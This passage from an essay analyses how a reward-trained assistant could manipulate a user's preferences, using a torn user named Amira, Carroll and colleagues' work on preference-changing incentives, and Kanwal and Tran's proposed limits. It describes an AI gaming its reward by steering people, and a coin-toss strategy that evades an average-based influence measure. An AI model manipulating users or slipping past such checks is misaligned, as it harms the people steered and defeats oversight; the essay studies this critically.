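Suppose the assistant always books the better evening and receives that evening's score as its reward. When Amira is evenly torn, with $w$ at 1/2, it earns 6.5, the lowest reward at any weight. If she leans a little towards her family, with $w$ at 0.6, it earns 7.2. If she leans equally far towards her work, with $w$ at 0.4, it earns 7. Pushing her in either direction therefore raises the assistant's reward. The reward is highest, at 10, if she cares only about her family, compared with 9 if she cares only about her work. Other things being equal,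 an assistant trained on this reward would learn to make her care only about her family, because she is then easiest to satisfy.

The assistant could manipulate her without planning to. If she happened to see photographs of the children on Friday afternoons and then rated her evenings higher, training would strengthen whatever led the assistant to show them. A platform could do the same to Nadia, who is torn about the hour she spends on furious political posts, if it found that outrage was easier to supply than calm.

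Someone who agrees with Frankfurt might not mind. Amira would end up less divided and more satisfied, and if ambivalence is a disease, the assistant would have treated it. But the assistant settled her on her family because that earned the most reward, and it would have settled her on her work if good writing evenings had been easier to provide. Neither of her wishes gave it a reason to choose on that basis.

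According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues study this incentive by treating a person's preferences as part of the world that a system's actions can change. They show that common training methods favour preferences from different times. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences she had at the start, human feedback favours her later judgement, and recommender systems favour whatever engages her now. If a system is judged by preferences it can affect, it may score well by changing them. Kanwal and Tran also cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to their news feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. This shows that a system can affect people on a large scale without arguing with them, though expressing more cheerful emotions is a much smaller change than reordering one's life.

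Kanwal and Tran think that some influence is unavoidable and that much of it is harmless or good, as when a tutor gets a child interested in chemistry. They would let a system improve people's wellbeing only within certain limits. One is on how far and how fast it may move a person's preferences, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention. Another is that the person must endorse what happened when she looks back on it. They present these limits as a sketch and leave the details of measurement open.

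Neither limit would protect ambivalent people much. If the assistant moves Amira's weight from 0.5 to 0.55, the family evening scores 6.85 and the evening's work 6.25, so she goes from being torn to having a preference. The same small change would make no practical difference to a friend who started at 0.8. A limit loose enough to allow a system any ordinary effect on people may therefore let it settle Amira's conflict for her. Looking back, she would probably approve, because she would be judging by the preference it had given her.

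The first limit can also miss influence, because Kanwal and Tran compare a person's average preferences under the system with her average under the baseline. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin and then pushes Amira hard, to a weight of 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the result. The average is still 0.5, so by this measure the assistant has had no influence. Comparing the whole spread of outcomes would reveal the influence, because without the assistant she would have stayed near the middle.

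They also propose a limit on conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which range from passing wants to lasting values. The aim is to stop systems from creating such conflict, as a feed does when it keeps someone scrolling long after she wanted to be asleep. But their formula adds up all the conflict a person experiences, including any that predates the system. Someone who starts with a lot of conflict could exceed the limit whatever the system did, unless it made her less divided. For Tess, who has already sided with her family, that might be welcome. Amira's conflict is between two lasting commitments, so a measure that compares different layers might miss it. If the designers extended the measure to cover conflicts like hers, the assistant would have a second reason, besides the reward, to steer her toward one commitment. They could avoid this by counting only the conflict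 that the assistant itself had caused.
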